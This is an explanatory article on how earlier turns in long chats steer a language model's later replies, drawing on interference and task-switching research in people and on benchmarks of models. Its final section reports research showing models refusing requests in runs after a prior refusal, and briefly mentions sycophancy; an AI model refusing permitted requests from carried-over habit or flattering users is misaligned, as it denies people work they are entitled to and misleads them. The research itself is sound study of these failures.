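# How earlier turns steer a language model's later behaviour in long conversations

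## What does a language model carry over from earlier turns?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes how probable each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further on text laid out as conversations, so that the continuation takes the form of a reply. Such a model keeps no separate record of the conversation. The start of a conversation can affect the fortieth reply only if the words from the start, or a summary of them, are still part of the input.

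Context carryover is any effect of earlier turns on a later reply, wanted or not. Most people want much of it. For example, someone who has mentioned a nut allergy expects the model to take it into account when they later ask for a recipe. But the same mechanism lets finished tasks, withdrawn instructions and the model's own mistakes affect later replies, because they also remain in the history. The history is everything in the conversation before the current request: the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places at the top), the user's messages, the model's replies and the results of tools such as web search.

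### One text, sent again at every turn

A chat appears on screen as a series of messages, but the model receives it as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, whose software many developers use to run open models, describes the conversion. Each message has a role (system, user or assistant) and content. A template joins the messages and adds special tokens that show who is speaking and where each message ends. The software then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Without this marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

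These markers separate speakers but don't indicate when a task is over, an instruction no longer applies or an answer has turned out to be wrong.

A language model keeps no memory of a conversation between one message and the next. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request as "independent and stateless", so the conversation continues only because the application sends the old messages along with the new one. OpenAI can also store the conversation on its own servers, which saves the developer some work, but the old tokens are still processed as input each time and the developer still pays for them. Because the model relies on the messages it is sent, developers can include assistant messages that it never wrote, a practice allowed by OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Nothing in the token sequence distinguishes these messages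 from the model's real replies.

A language model can carry over only what fits in its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines this as all the text a model can refer to while generating a reply, including the reply itself, and compares it to working memory. The window holds a million tokens on most of Anthropic's current Claude models and 200,000 on the rest. A million tokens is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's tutorial for lay readers, *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, and hardly anyone types that much. Documents, tool results and the model's own written reasoning fill the window faster than the user's messages do. When it is full, software has to shorten the history, either by compaction (replacing it with a summary) or by cutting parts of it. ChatGPT cuts very long conversations, favouring the newest and most relevant material,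 and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know which parts the model can still see.

### How old text reaches a new reply

Inside the model, the step that lets one piece of text affect another is attention. To work out the next token, the model scores every earlier token for how well it matches what this position needs, and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the share that goes to the passage holding the answer as

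$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_{j \neq *} e^{s_j}}$$

where $s^*$ is that passage's score and the $s_j$ are the scores of everything else. (A real model does this many times over, in many layers, with different scores each time.) An exponential is never zero, so no visible token's share drops to exactly nothing, however stale the token is. The formula also shows why some old text matters far more than other old text. Suppose the passage scores 10 and a thousand unrelated tokens score 0. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, the passage keeps 96% of the attention. Add a single near-copy that also scores 10, and the share falls to 49%.

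A user's correction cannot change how the model represented the earlier message, because the model builds its internal representation of each token only from the tokens up to that point. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studied the effect of this on eight open models in dialogues about things like bookings, where users change their minds. After a change, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could identify the old value at its original mention 87 to 90% of the time, and the new value at its own mention 89 to 94% of the time (guessing would score 50%). The models did give the old value less weight: hiding a mention from attention shifted the model's preference away from that value by about 15 log-probability units when the value was current, but by about 6 when the user had already replaced it. However, by four turns after a change, four of the eight models relied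 more on the old mention than on the new one, and the other four showed no statistically significant difference.

Earlier turns can also affect a model through in-context learning, which means picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that store what the model knows). A model shown five film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", will label a sixth. *LLM Task Interference* (Gupta, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) treats chat history as a set of such examples. A series of requests and replies has the same form as a deliberate demonstration, and nothing in the history indicates that the user did not mean it as one.

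Many assistants now also keep memory between sessions. Software saves notes about the user and inserts them into the context of later chats, where they become part of the history. According to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, ChatGPT in 2024 saved a fact mainly when the user told it to. From 2025 a background process also drew on past chats, and the 2026 system revises its notes over time because they become outdated. OpenAI gives the example of a user who once wanted dinner in Singapore and still gets Singapore restaurants after flying home. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, that memories from one area of a user's life can affect replies about another.

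### Carryover as a difference between two distributions

Let $u$ be the current request, $h$ the earlier turns and $y$ the reply. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same input can produce many replies, with probabilities given by $p(y \mid u, h)$. Carryover is the difference between this distribution and $p(y \mid u)$, the distribution for the same request with no earlier turns.

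*Semantic Variability of Replies Across LLMs* (2026) collected 100 replies from each model to each of a set of chat messages with the earlier conversation in place, and 100 without it. The two sets were only moderately alike, with a median similarity of about 0.40 to 0.45 for every model. Replies to the same input also differ, so this figure needs to be compared with the similarity among such replies. The history changed the spread of replies as well as the typical reply; GPT-4o mini's replies to a given message resembled one another less when the history was included.

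Gupta and colleagues boil the difference down to one number. They take the reply $y^*$ that the model finds most likely without any history and average

$$\log p(y^* \mid u) - \log p(y^* \mid u, h)$$

over many requests and histories. Zero means that the history left $y^*$ as likely as before, and a positive value means that it made $y^*$ less likely. The score can miss things. If some other reply gains enough probability to overtake $y^*$, the answer changes while the score hardly moves.

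### What a good reply should depend on

Gupta and colleagues studied abrupt changes of task, such as from labelling film reviews to algebra, and say that in these cases the reply should ideally depend only on the new request, not on the history. Applied to every conversation, this rule would discard context that later requests depend on. Tannenbaum (2026), in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, gives a constructed example in which a user asks for a light travel laptop, adds that it must cost under $900 and run Linux well, and then writes "Not that one. Which is better?" The last message can't be understood without the earlier ones. Tannenbaum also searched real conversations for explicit cues such as a budget, a place or a correction. In 50% of 670 commercial chats and 45% of 7,463 chats from a public research collection, at least one cue appeared in the earlier messages but not in the last. Among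 chats with five or more user messages, the figure was above 70% in both sets.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 36% of follow-up messages in real chats stand alone. But in the same study, deleting the whole history substantially lowered the quality of the replies.

So the reply should depend on the history, but only through the part that matters:

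$$p(y \mid u, h) = p(y \mid u, R(h))$$

Here $R(h)$ is the part of the history relevant to the current request. (Strictly, $R$ also depends on $u$, because a new request changes what is relevant.) A model that meets this condition has context isolation, meaning that only the relevant part of the history affects its reply. Retention, the correct use of earlier information that the request needs, is a separate requirement, because a model that ignored the whole history would have perfect context isolation but no retention.

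Every model satisfies the equation if $R(h) = h$, so the equation is informative only once $R is specified$. Some memory systems do specify it. *CueMem* (2026), for instance, selects a subset of the past dialogue for each question and has the model answer from that subset alone. In some tasks, $R$ can be computed. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, ran 100-turn bookkeeping dialogues in which, for example, crates arrive at a warehouse and the user asks how many are there now. Everything relevant fits in one line of a ledger. With the full transcript, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns. When a separate program kept the ledger and gave the model only that, accuracy stayed more than 0.5 higher. The models were small or fairly old, and using the ledger shortened the input, removed earlier mistakes and guaranteed a correct total, so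 the gap is best taken as a measure of how much a perfect $R$ can improve accuracy.

In ordinary conversation, whether an earlier fact is relevant depends on what the user means. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) grades relevance by whether the user would think of the fact when making the request. A liking for Sichuan food is irrelevant to a question about the weather and may be relevant to a dinner order, while being vegetarian is always relevant to a dinner order. What should carry over can also depend on a single word. In a real chat that Huang and colleagues reproduce, the user had code for UMAP, a method for drawing complicated data in two dimensions, and asked for t-SNE, a different method, "instead". The model needed to keep the data and the purpose, but it also kept a distance setting that belonged to UMAP, which broke the code.

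OpenAI's guidance has the same difficulty. Under it, a later message cancels an earlier instruction of equal authority if it contradicts the instruction or makes it irrelevant, for instance by changing the context. But it can be hard to tell a follow-up question from a change of subject. In those cases, the model should lean towards assuming that the earlier context still counts, using common-sense cues such as how long the user was away. This approach is sensible, but it doesn't define when earlier context stops counting.

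### A wedding toast after a debugging session

Suppose a user has spent forty messages looking for a bug in a booking website. Early on, she told the assistant to answer in one line. She gave a hosting budget of $400 a month and later corrected it to $600. The assistant wrongly guessed that time zones were causing the bug. She also mentioned that she had to finish by Friday because her sister Marta was getting married on Saturday. Now she writes, "Write a toast for my sister's wedding."

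| In the history | For the toast | If she then returns to the website |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer in one line" | Set aside | Follow again |
| Budget of $400, corrected to $600 | Set aside both figures | Use $600 only |
| Wrong guess about time zones | Set aside | Treat as ruled out |
| Marta's name | Use | Set aside |

The right-hand column shows why software cannot simply delete whatever the toast does not need. The one-line rule is difficult to handle because she never withdrew it. A model that followed OpenAI's advice to assume continuity could defend a one-line toast, though almost anyone would see that the rule was about debugging. The table also leaves out the forty short technical answers now in the history, which may matter as much as the rule because they serve as examples for in-context learning. A model could rightly drop the rule but still imitate those answers and write a toast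 that is too short.

### Forgetting, length and steering

The toast could go wrong for different reasons. If it leaves out Marta's name, the problem is forgetting. Either the software cut the message containing her name, or the name is still in the context window and the model failed to use it. If the toast is clumsy, and would have been just as clumsy after the same number of tokens of meaningless text, the cause is the length of the input. If it is one line long and ends with a joke about time zones, the content of the earlier turns has steered the model.

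People easily confuse failing to follow an active rule with obeying a revoked one, and one model can do both in the same conversation. *StateWise* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on rules that users add and revoke during a conversation. The model followed 89% of the active rules at the first turn and 65% at the eighth. It also kept obeying revoked rules on 11% of the turns after the change. Reminding the model of every rule ever given might help it follow the active ones, but would probably make it obey revoked ones more often.

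Studies disagree about whether longer inputs by themselves make language models perform worse. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding, and found that performance fell by between 14% and 85% as inputs grew, even when the models could retrieve everything relevant. Performance still fell when the extra text was blank space, and when the experimenters masked it so that the models could not attend to it. Liu tested small models on a simpler task, finding a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long input. Up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler had little effect on one of them, with accuracy staying between 96 and 100%. When similar statements filled the same space, some giving the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21%.

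When Liu hid the neutral filler, as the earlier study had done, accuracy fell by 46 percentage points, but it did not fall when the same filler was visible. Hiding text leaves long gaps in the position numbering, which do not occur in training, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of length. The blank-space result is better evidence. On a multiple-choice exam, one of Liu's models fell from 59% to 36% at 4,096 tokens with blank padding. Rival content therefore seems to harm retrieval far more than length does, but length may well harm reasoning by itself. Liu's retrieval models had at most 3 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size in current assistants.

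Users also have trouble telling these failures apart from the model's output. In Liu's test the right code was in the input, but a user who got the wrong one back would probably say that the model had forgotten it. The failures involving the $400 and the $600 in the debugging session are hard to tell apart in the same way.

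## What are interference and switch costs, and do models show them?

In the debugging session, the user gave a budget of $400 and later corrected it to $600. If the model then uses $400, older material has disrupted its recall of newer material, which psychologists call proactive interference. If she asks for her first figure and the model answers $600, newer material has disrupted its recall of older material, which is retroactive interference. A switch cost is the loss of speed or accuracy when a task follows a different task rather than the same one, as when the toast follows forty messages of debugging.

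Experiments on interference in people go back to the 1890s. *Interference theory*, MacLeod's history of the field, describes how John Bergström had people sort 80 cards into piles by the word or picture on each card, then sort the deck again with the piles in new positions. The second sort took much longer, and people kept putting cards where the old piles had been. To check whether they were just tired, Bergström also gave people two decks with different words or pictures. The second deck took about as long as the first.

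### Proactive interference in people

In 1957, Benton Underwood gathered experiments in which people learned a list and recalled it a day later. The more lists they had learned beforehand, the less they recalled of the last one. This changed the view of most researchers, who for decades had blamed forgetting on what people learn afterwards. Underwood argued that earlier research had overstated the normal rate of forgetting, perhaps threefold, because nearly all the participants had learned several lists.

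A single earlier item can be enough to interfere with recall. In a common test of short-term memory, people hear three consonants, count backwards for up to 18 seconds to prevent rehearsal, and then try to recall the consonants. Averaged over many trials, recall falls from almost perfect to below 10% as the counting gets longer. In 1962, Keppel and Underwood looked at the first few trials separately. Berman, Jonides and Lewis (2009) point out that people forgot little or nothing on the first trial, however long they counted. In one of the experiments, recall settled at 99% on the first trial but at 58% on the third. Malmberg, Criss and colleagues (2012) summarise the result as forgetting that grows with both the length of the distraction and the number of earlier trials. In *Short Term Forgetting in the Absence of Proactive Interference*, Baddeley and Scott tested each person only once and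 still found some forgetting, though less than with repeated trials. Earlier trials therefore cause much of the loss but not all of it.

In a review, Bäuml calls proactive interference fairly persistent, but changing the material can release people from it, as Wickens, Born and Allen showed in 1963. In the version of the experiment that became standard, people try to remember three fruits on each of three trials, and their recall gets worse with each trial. On the fourth trial, some people get three more fruits and others get three animals, and those given animals recall far more.

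A later experiment by Gardiner, Craik and Birtwistle used a subtler change, from outdoor games to indoor games. People benefited only if the experimenters pointed the change out. However, pointing it out worked just as well after people had seen the words, when they were about to recall them. A hint given that late could not have changed how they took the words in, so it must have helped them search their memory.

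People can also use an instruction to forget. MacLeod describes a 1965 experiment by Muther in which people saw 20 items and learned that they could forget 10 of them. They remembered the other 10 considerably better than people who had to remember all 20, but not as well as people who had seen only 10. But the instruction doesn't erase anything. In another experiment, people later recognised words they had been told to forget as often as words they hadn't been told to forget.

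### Overwriting a value many times

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, turned this research into a test for language models called PI-LLM. The model reads a stream of pairs, each made of a key (a category such as "tools") and a value (a member of that category). Each key gets a new value many times, with the updates for different keys mixed together. At the end the model has to give the current value of every key. Here is their small example, sorted by key:

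| Key | Values, oldest first | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Visual art | Braque, Pollock, Basquiat, seascape | seascape |
| Tools | hook remover, plunger, ruler, hammer | hammer |
| Landform | moraine, plain, valley, dune | dune |

A model that answers "seascape, ruler, dune" gets two of the three values right. "Ruler" came just before the correct value, "hammer", so proactive interference would produce this error. With $k$ keys and $n$ values for each, the stream contains $k(n-1)$ outdated values, which is 9 in the example and 18,354 in the largest version of the test, with 46 keys and 400 values for each.

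Finding the answer should be easy, since it is always the last value given for the key. Yet accuracy fell in every model tested, roughly according to

$$A(n) \approx a - b \log n$$

where $a$ and $b$ differ between models. Under this formula, every doubling of $n$ costs the same number of percentage points. If going from 10 values to 20 costs 8 points, going from 200 to 400 also costs 8, so the first few outdated values do the most damage each. Medium-sized models started out perfect and, with one exception, were at or near zero by 400 values. The largest models still did fairly well at that point. Among open models, size predicted resistance to interference and the length of the context window did not, although the two together explained only 26% of the differences.

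The wrong answers also changed as the number of updates grew. They were mostly values from just before the correct one when there were few updates, and came from further back as more were added. With the most updates, models often gave values that had never appeared.

Wang and Sun contrast this decline with human memory, in which extra updates stop doing much harm after a certain point. Their source for this plateau is *Updating of working memory* (Oberauer and Vockenberg, 2009), in which people remembered several letters or patterns in different positions and replaced them up to 20 times. The models were still getting worse far beyond 20 updates, and nobody knows how people would do with 400. Oberauer and Vockenberg also found that old pairings leave a trace in memory, since people updated faster when a discarded item came back in its old position.

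The contrast is clearer when models are given instructions. Late in the stream, Wang and Sun inserted an instruction to forget all previous updates to a key. At 100 updates per key, this improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and it made GPT-4.1 mini less accurate. Errors also clustered on the values just before the instruction, as if it had drawn attention to them. Asking models to work out first where the answer would be didn't help. They correctly located it at the end but still gave outdated values. In the experiment with indoor games, by contrast, a hint at the moment of recall was enough.

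One intervention did help a lot. Wang and Sun split the stream of updates with a fake exchange in which the user asked for the current values, the assistant gave made-up answers, and the user then announced a new set of updates. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. Stating that one session had ended and another had begun had little effect, so an exchange that looks finished may mark a boundary better than a statement that there is one. But the fake exchange weakens the influence of everything before it, including facts that the user still needs. The experiments ended in May 2025, so newer models may respond better to plain instructions.

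### Is it length or competing content?

More updates also make the input longer. To separate the two effects, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same length and varied how many of the 46 keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick got almost everything right with two keys and less than 5% right with all 46. Length can't explain that difference, but the result doesn't show that outdated values caused it either, because those were also the same in both cases. The difference between the cases was the number of answers the model had to give. People have a similar difficulty, called output interference, in which recalling some items makes it harder to recall the rest.

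Liu's test with the river's secret code, described in the previous section, varies the content more directly. Similar statements did far more harm than neutral filler, and nearly all of the harm came from statements that gave the river a different code. With no rival code in an input of 2,048 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B assigned the right code about 97% of the probability it assigned in a short input. This fell to about 25% with one rival code, 11% with two and 3% with six or more. Up to five statements about the codes of other things made almost no difference. This resembles the human findings, in which old material does the most harm when it answers the same question as the new material.

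Liu also measured how much of the model's attention went to the correct statement. Across five models, this explained 35 to 58% of the variation in the loss, and the length of the input explained 2 to 8%. On Qwen2.5-1.5B the loss stayed near zero until the share of attention fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. Liu didn't test whether changing the attention would change the answers, so the link may not be causal.

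The rival codes are also ambiguous. If one sentence says that the river's code is 4821 and another says 7350, the test gives no way to tell which is right. Even a perfect reader would have to guess, so part of the loss comes from the question itself. PI-LLM avoids this by asking for the current value, and models still fail. This strengthens the case that competing content causes most of the loss when a model has to look something up.

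### The first value or the last?

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, compared retroactive and proactive interference in 39 models. They used streams like those in PI-LLM, with 46 categories and up to 300 values per category, and asked for either the first or the last value in each category of the same streams. With three values per category, models averaged 94% on both questions. With 300, they averaged 25% on first values but only 3% on last values. Every model resisted retroactive interference better than proactive interference.

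The errors also differed. When asked for the last value, models most often gave an earlier value from the right category (56% of errors). When asked for the first, they most often gave no value. Invented values made up less than 1% of errors in both cases, although Wang and Sun had found many at high loads.

The gap varied widely between models. OpenAI's o1 scored 186 out of about 188 for first values and 22 for last values, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that attention favours early text because every later token can draw on it. If so, Claude Opus 4.5's scores show that a model can largely overcome this bias. The design may also make first values easier to find, since they seem to come together in a block at the start, while the last values are scattered among other updates.

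Some of the study's details are unreliable. It gives GPT-5 and o1 the same score for first values, even though GPT-5's accuracy at 300 values was 38% and o1's was 100%. It also reports that larger models resist retroactive interference better, but not proactive interference. That finding relies on estimated model sizes, and the study lists GPT-4.1 nano as the same size as the full GPT-4.1, which is hard to believe. The overall direction doesn't depend on these figures, because all 39 models showed it.

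Chattaraj and Raj say that people typically show the opposite pattern, and cite Underwood's 1957 article among their evidence. MacLeod's history supports this only in part. In the early 1940s, experiments in which people learned two lists did find more retroactive than proactive interference, though in one the difference was small. In 1948 Underwood had people learn two lists in quick succession. After five hours they recalled the second list better, but after two days they recalled both equally well, because they had forgotten some of the second list and none of the first. Underwood's 1957 article is an odd source for Chattaraj and Raj's claim, because it argued that forgetting in everyday life comes mainly from earlier learning.

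The opposite pattern therefore holds for people who learn two lists and take a test soon afterwards. This test may be the fairest comparison with a model, which answers as soon as it has read the stream, but the pattern isn't a general fact about human memory. According to Wixted (2004), the classical theory of interference collapsed more than thirty years earlier, and researchers now usually say that both kinds of interference may matter.

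### Switching tasks

Rogers and Monsell published a standard experiment on task switching in 1995. People saw pairs such as "G7" and judged the letter (vowel or consonant) twice, then the digit (odd or even) twice, and so on. They were slower whenever the task changed, even though they knew the change was coming. More time to prepare reduced this switch cost but didn't remove it.

A year earlier, Allport, Styles and Hsieh had proposed that switching takes time because the old task stays active for a while and competes with the new one. In their experiments, people switched between reading colour words and naming the colour of the ink. Reading is easier, yet switching back to reading slowed them more than switching to ink naming. On this account, people have to suppress the habit of reading to name the ink, and the suppression takes time to fade.

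Oberauer, Souza and colleagues (2013) connect this research with the work on updating. They distinguish the part of working memory that holds what a person is thinking about from the part that holds what to do with it, and tested whether the two work in similar ways. In the debugging session, the $400 budget is the first kind of content, and answering in one line is the second.

Gupta and colleagues tested task switching in four models from 2023 or earlier. Each model saw up to six requests from one task, with correct answers filled in, and then a request from another task. The study's sensitivity score, introduced in the previous section, measures how much the history reduces the likelihood of the reply the model would have favoured without it. When Llama 2 7B switched from film reviews to algebra, the score was 9.91, so the history made the original reply about 20,000 times less likely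 on average. For Mistral 7B, the score was 0.83, or about 2.3 times less likely.

A high score doesn't necessarily mean harm. Llama's highest score on the algebra questions, 31.51, came when the history was also algebra, so there was no switch, and its accuracy hardly changed. The examples probably altered how Llama worded its answers, which makes the original wording less likely even if the chosen option is the same.

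The effects on accuracy were mixed. After six news summaries, all four models did worse at algebra on average, losing 8 to 23% of their original accuracy. GPT-3.5 lost 10% ± 11%. After film reviews, two models did worse and two did better. When the models classified film reviews after another task, their accuracy rarely changed by more than 3%.

The algebra results are also weaker evidence than they look. The test had only 99 questions with four options each. Without any history, Mistral got 21% right and Llama 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they had little skill for a task switch to disrupt. Mistral's 12% gain after film reviews amounts to two or three more correct answers. GPT-4's results are more informative because it got 59% right. Its score fell by 8 to 9%, or about five questions, after each of the three other tasks.

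### Compared with what?

Gupta and colleagues compared each result with the model's accuracy without any history. Psychologists define a switch cost differently, by comparing a change of task with a repetition of the same task. Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, use this definition for models:

$$\Delta = 100 \cdot \frac{E_{\text{switch}} - E_{\text{same}}}{E_{\text{same}}}$$

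Here $E_{\text{switch}}$ is the score after a history from another task and $E_{\text{same}}$ is the score after a history from the same task. The choice of definition can reverse the conclusion. The table below applies both definitions to the averages that Gupta and colleagues report for algebra after film reviews.

| Model | Compared with no history | Compared with a history of algebra |
|---|---|---|
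| GPT-3.5 | +2% | −12% |
| GPT-4 | −9% | −9% |
| Llama 2 7B | −13% | −12% |
| Mistral 7B | +12% | −16% |

Mistral's accuracy after film reviews is the same in both columns. It looks like a gain in the first column because Mistral did even worse with no history, and a loss in the second because algebra examples helped it more than film reviews did. The first column helps someone decide whether to start a new chat. The second is closer to a human switch cost, but it combines any harm from the old task with the loss of helpful examples of the new one.

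Kawarada and colleagues tested how four models handled switches between text-only tasks and tasks with images, after one, three or five examples. Switching from text to images after five examples lowered scores by 19 to 43%, depending on the model. Switching from images to text lowered them by less than 8%. Changing how much reasoning the task required did not measurably lower scores.

Kawarada and colleagues' examples suggest that part of the loss comes from answers that were longer than the scoring allowed. This is a simpler explanation than their own, which is that a long run of text overwhelms the models' ability to process images. GPT-4.1 mini answered one image question with "yes" when it followed other image questions, and with "Yes, the leaves are large" when it followed multiple-choice mathematics questions. The second answer shows that the model had understood the picture, but the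 scoring required one word. Across that set of questions, its average answer grew from 1.7 words to 3.7. Only the earlier image questions show the model how short an answer should be. Running the same questions with no history would help to show how much of the loss is due to missing examples.

### Ignoring a competing answer

In the Stroop task, people see a word such as "red" printed in blue and have to name the colour of the ink. The task measures how well they follow an instruction to ignore a strong cue, which context isolation also requires. It doesn't measure carryover from earlier turns, because the competing answer is part of the item itself.

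*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models a written version of the Stroop task, with a label in place of the ink colour. The models were right 93% of the time when the word and the label agreed, and 56% of the time when they conflicted. In an earlier study of the original task, people's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. On the conflicting items, models wrongly answered with the word 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

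The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters came much closer to people. Conflict raised their error rate by about 4 percentage points more than it raised people's, with an uncertainty range from 3 points less to 14 points more. Elsewhere, the study gives this excess as 9 points. Across all the models, however, the trend with size wasn't statistically reliable. The human error rates also leave out most of the effect on people, who respond to conflict mainly by slowing down, because the written version doesn't measure timing.

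Larger models did no better on another task in the set, the 2-back task, which is closer to the problem of old material in a conversation. Letters appear one at a time, and the task is to identify whether the current letter matches the one two places earlier. Models wrongly reported a match for ordinary non-matching letters 33% of the time, compared with 7% for people. In the nine larger models the gap was, if anything, wider, at 35 points, though again with a wide margin of error. Every earlier letter was still in the input, so the models had the information needed to answer correctly.

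### Where the comparison fails

When a person forgets the first list, the experimenter can't tell whether the memory is gone or just hard to reach. A model still has the exact text unless software has removed it, which gives it some advantages over people. In CogBattery, models repeated lists of nine digits correctly 75% of the time, against 33% for people. On the first attempt at a list of 16 words, models recalled 13.5 and people recalled 7.2. People improved with each repetition of the list, but the models didn't. A model that gives an outdated value has failed to pick the current one from text it can still read. The terms limited "working memory", used by Wang and Sun, and "consolidation", which Chattaraj and Raj borrow from research on how memories become stable, describe the pattern of results without identifying a mechanism.

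People also seem able to remove information from working memory. *Removal of Information from Working Memory* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Oberauer, 2013) introduced a way to measure this removal separately from the rest of memory updating. A model can give an old token less attention, but it can't delete the token from its input.

People can also benefit from a pause between tasks. Bergström's card sorters suffered less interference when he left up to eight minutes between the two sorts, and the people in Rogers and Monsell's experiment used a pause to prepare. A model does nothing between messages. If the user comes back the next day, the model receives the same text as it would have a minute later, apart from any timestamp that the software adds. The nearest thing to preparation is text that the model writes before it answers. In Wang and Sun's tests, only the weakest of four models did better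 with a version that reasons in writing first.

Models also don't get tired. Bergström needed extra decks of cards to rule out fatigue, but a model's fortieth reply can be worse than its first only because the input is different. An experimenter can delete one old message, run the same request again and see what changes. This isn't possible with a person, who can't unlearn the first list before retaking the test.

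## How can one tell that earlier turns changed a model's behaviour?

Suppose a user asks for a wedding toast after forty messages of debugging, and the model writes only one line. The debugging may have caused this, or the model may write short toasts in any conversation. A tester can check by sending the same request in a new chat. Because replies vary at random, the tester needs many toasts with the debugging history and many without it, to see whether one-line toasts are more common with the history.

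If a model responds differently after a debugging session than in an empty chat, the history changed its behaviour, but the tester still doesn't know which part of the history did. The session differs from the empty chat in its length, its layout as a conversation, the user's messages and the model's replies. Other controls hold some of these constant.

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
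|---|---|---|
| No history | The request alone as the cause | Whether content or mere length matters |
| History of the same task | An effect that any history would have | Whether the old task did harm or the same-task examples helped |
| Filler of equal length | Length as the whole cause | Whether any real conversation would do the same |
| Unrelated real history of equal length | Length and layout as the whole cause | Whether the unrelated chat has its own influence |
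| Same history with neutralised replies | The user's messages as the whole cause | Whether empty replies have their own influence |
| A copy of the conversation, probed and then discarded | The probe as the cause of later changes | Which part of the history caused a change |

An unrelated chat full of long essays might make the toast too long, so a tester should use many unrelated chats. Shuffling the original messages keeps the words the same but can change their meaning. For example, if the $600 message now comes before the $400 one, the current budget becomes $400.

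Neutralisation replaces the model's earlier replies with empty placeholders and reruns the conversation, as in the Turn Surgery method (see the next section). The instruction to answer in one line stays in place, so if the toasts return to a normal length, the forty short answers had made them short. However, a conversation where every assistant reply is empty is unusual, and that may also affect the model's behaviour.

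Asking a model about itself halfway through a session adds a question and an answer to the history, which can affect everything that follows. The last control is therefore to ask these questions in a copy of the session, as *ContextEcho* (2026), a test of coding assistants, does.

Long conversations can also differ from short ones in whether the original instructions are still there. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) varied conversation length and the presence of instructions separately in AI agents with an assigned persona. Going from 1 to 15 repeated exchanges didn't make the agents lose the persona more often. They sometimes lost it when it was removed from the system prompt, but never in the 20 runs that kept it there on every turn. With about ten runs at each length, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of length. Still, a tester who only compared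 early turns with late ones might blame length for failures caused by a missing instruction.

### The user reacts too

In a live conversation, the model's replies change what the user writes next. A user who gets curt answers may start asking curt questions, which the model then responds to. By the fortieth turn, it is hard to tell how much of a change in the model's behaviour came directly from its earlier replies and how much came from the user's reactions to them. Neutralisation doesn't solve this, because a user message such as "No, it isn't the time zones" still reveals the content of the deleted reply.

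A tester can remove the effect of the user's reactions to the model by writing all the user's messages in advance. This makes the conversation less natural, since the scripted user may thank the model for help it never gave. Alternatively, the tester can let people react freely and assign the history at random. In *MemUse* (2026), forty people talked daily to a diary companion, and each session randomly received one of seven memory set-ups, ranging from a summary of past conversations to large amounts of the original text. This measures the total effect of the memory, including people's reactions to it. The sessions aren't fully independent, though, because people remember the previous one and could read summaries of earlier conversations before they started.

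The person or model scoring the replies can also be biased by seeing which version of the assistant received an intervention. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues compared 27 conversations, pairing each of nine simulated users with three versions of the assistant. They removed the intervention prompts and system messages before other models scored the conversations.

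### Refusals that come in runs

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measure carryover without deleting or replacing anything. They look at whether a model that has just refused a request is more likely to refuse the next one. The method has four steps:

1. Sort a set of questions so that each is followed by a similar one, and ask them in that order.
2. Label each reply as a refusal or an answer. Simhi and colleagues did this by searching for phrases such as "I can't", and a manual check of labels for all the behaviours they studied found 6.5% of them wrong.
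3. Count how often a refusal follows a refusal, and how often an answer follows an answer.
4. Convert the counts to probabilities and add the two together.

This treats the conversation as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. The two states are refusing and answering. If the previous reply made no difference, the model would refuse with the same probability $p$ after a refusal as after an answer. It would answer with probability $1-p$ in both cases, so the sum would be $p + (1-p) = 1$.

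On SORRY-Bench, a set of questionable requests, three open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters gave, on average,

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{refused}) + P(\text{answer} \mid \text{answered}) = 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57$$

The models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after an answer, a gap of 57 percentage points. If each reply depended only on the one before it, as in a Markov chain, the gap would shrink to 57% of its size with each further turn, leaving 32 points after two turns and 6 after five. Simhi and colleagues found that replies two and three turns back still had a small effect of their own, so the Markov chain is only an approximation.

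The other behaviours they tested tended less strongly to occur in runs. The sum was 1.12 and 1.13 on two sets of factual questions, where the state was whether the answer was wrong. It was 1.14 and 1.33 on two tests of sycophancy, or telling users what they seem to want to hear. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the sum was between 0.99 and 1.40 on the same four sets.

Simhi and colleagues also examined the open models' internal states. At each position in the text, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers averaged the arrows at the start of refusals, did the same for other replies, and measured the angle between the two averages. It was between 34 and 67 degrees, depending on the model and the questions. For factual errors, the angle was between 6 and 14 degrees. Across 18 combinations of model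 and question set, larger angles tended to go with larger sums (rank correlation 0.78). Simhi and colleagues describe this as a "geometric trap", in which the model has further to turn to leave its current state.

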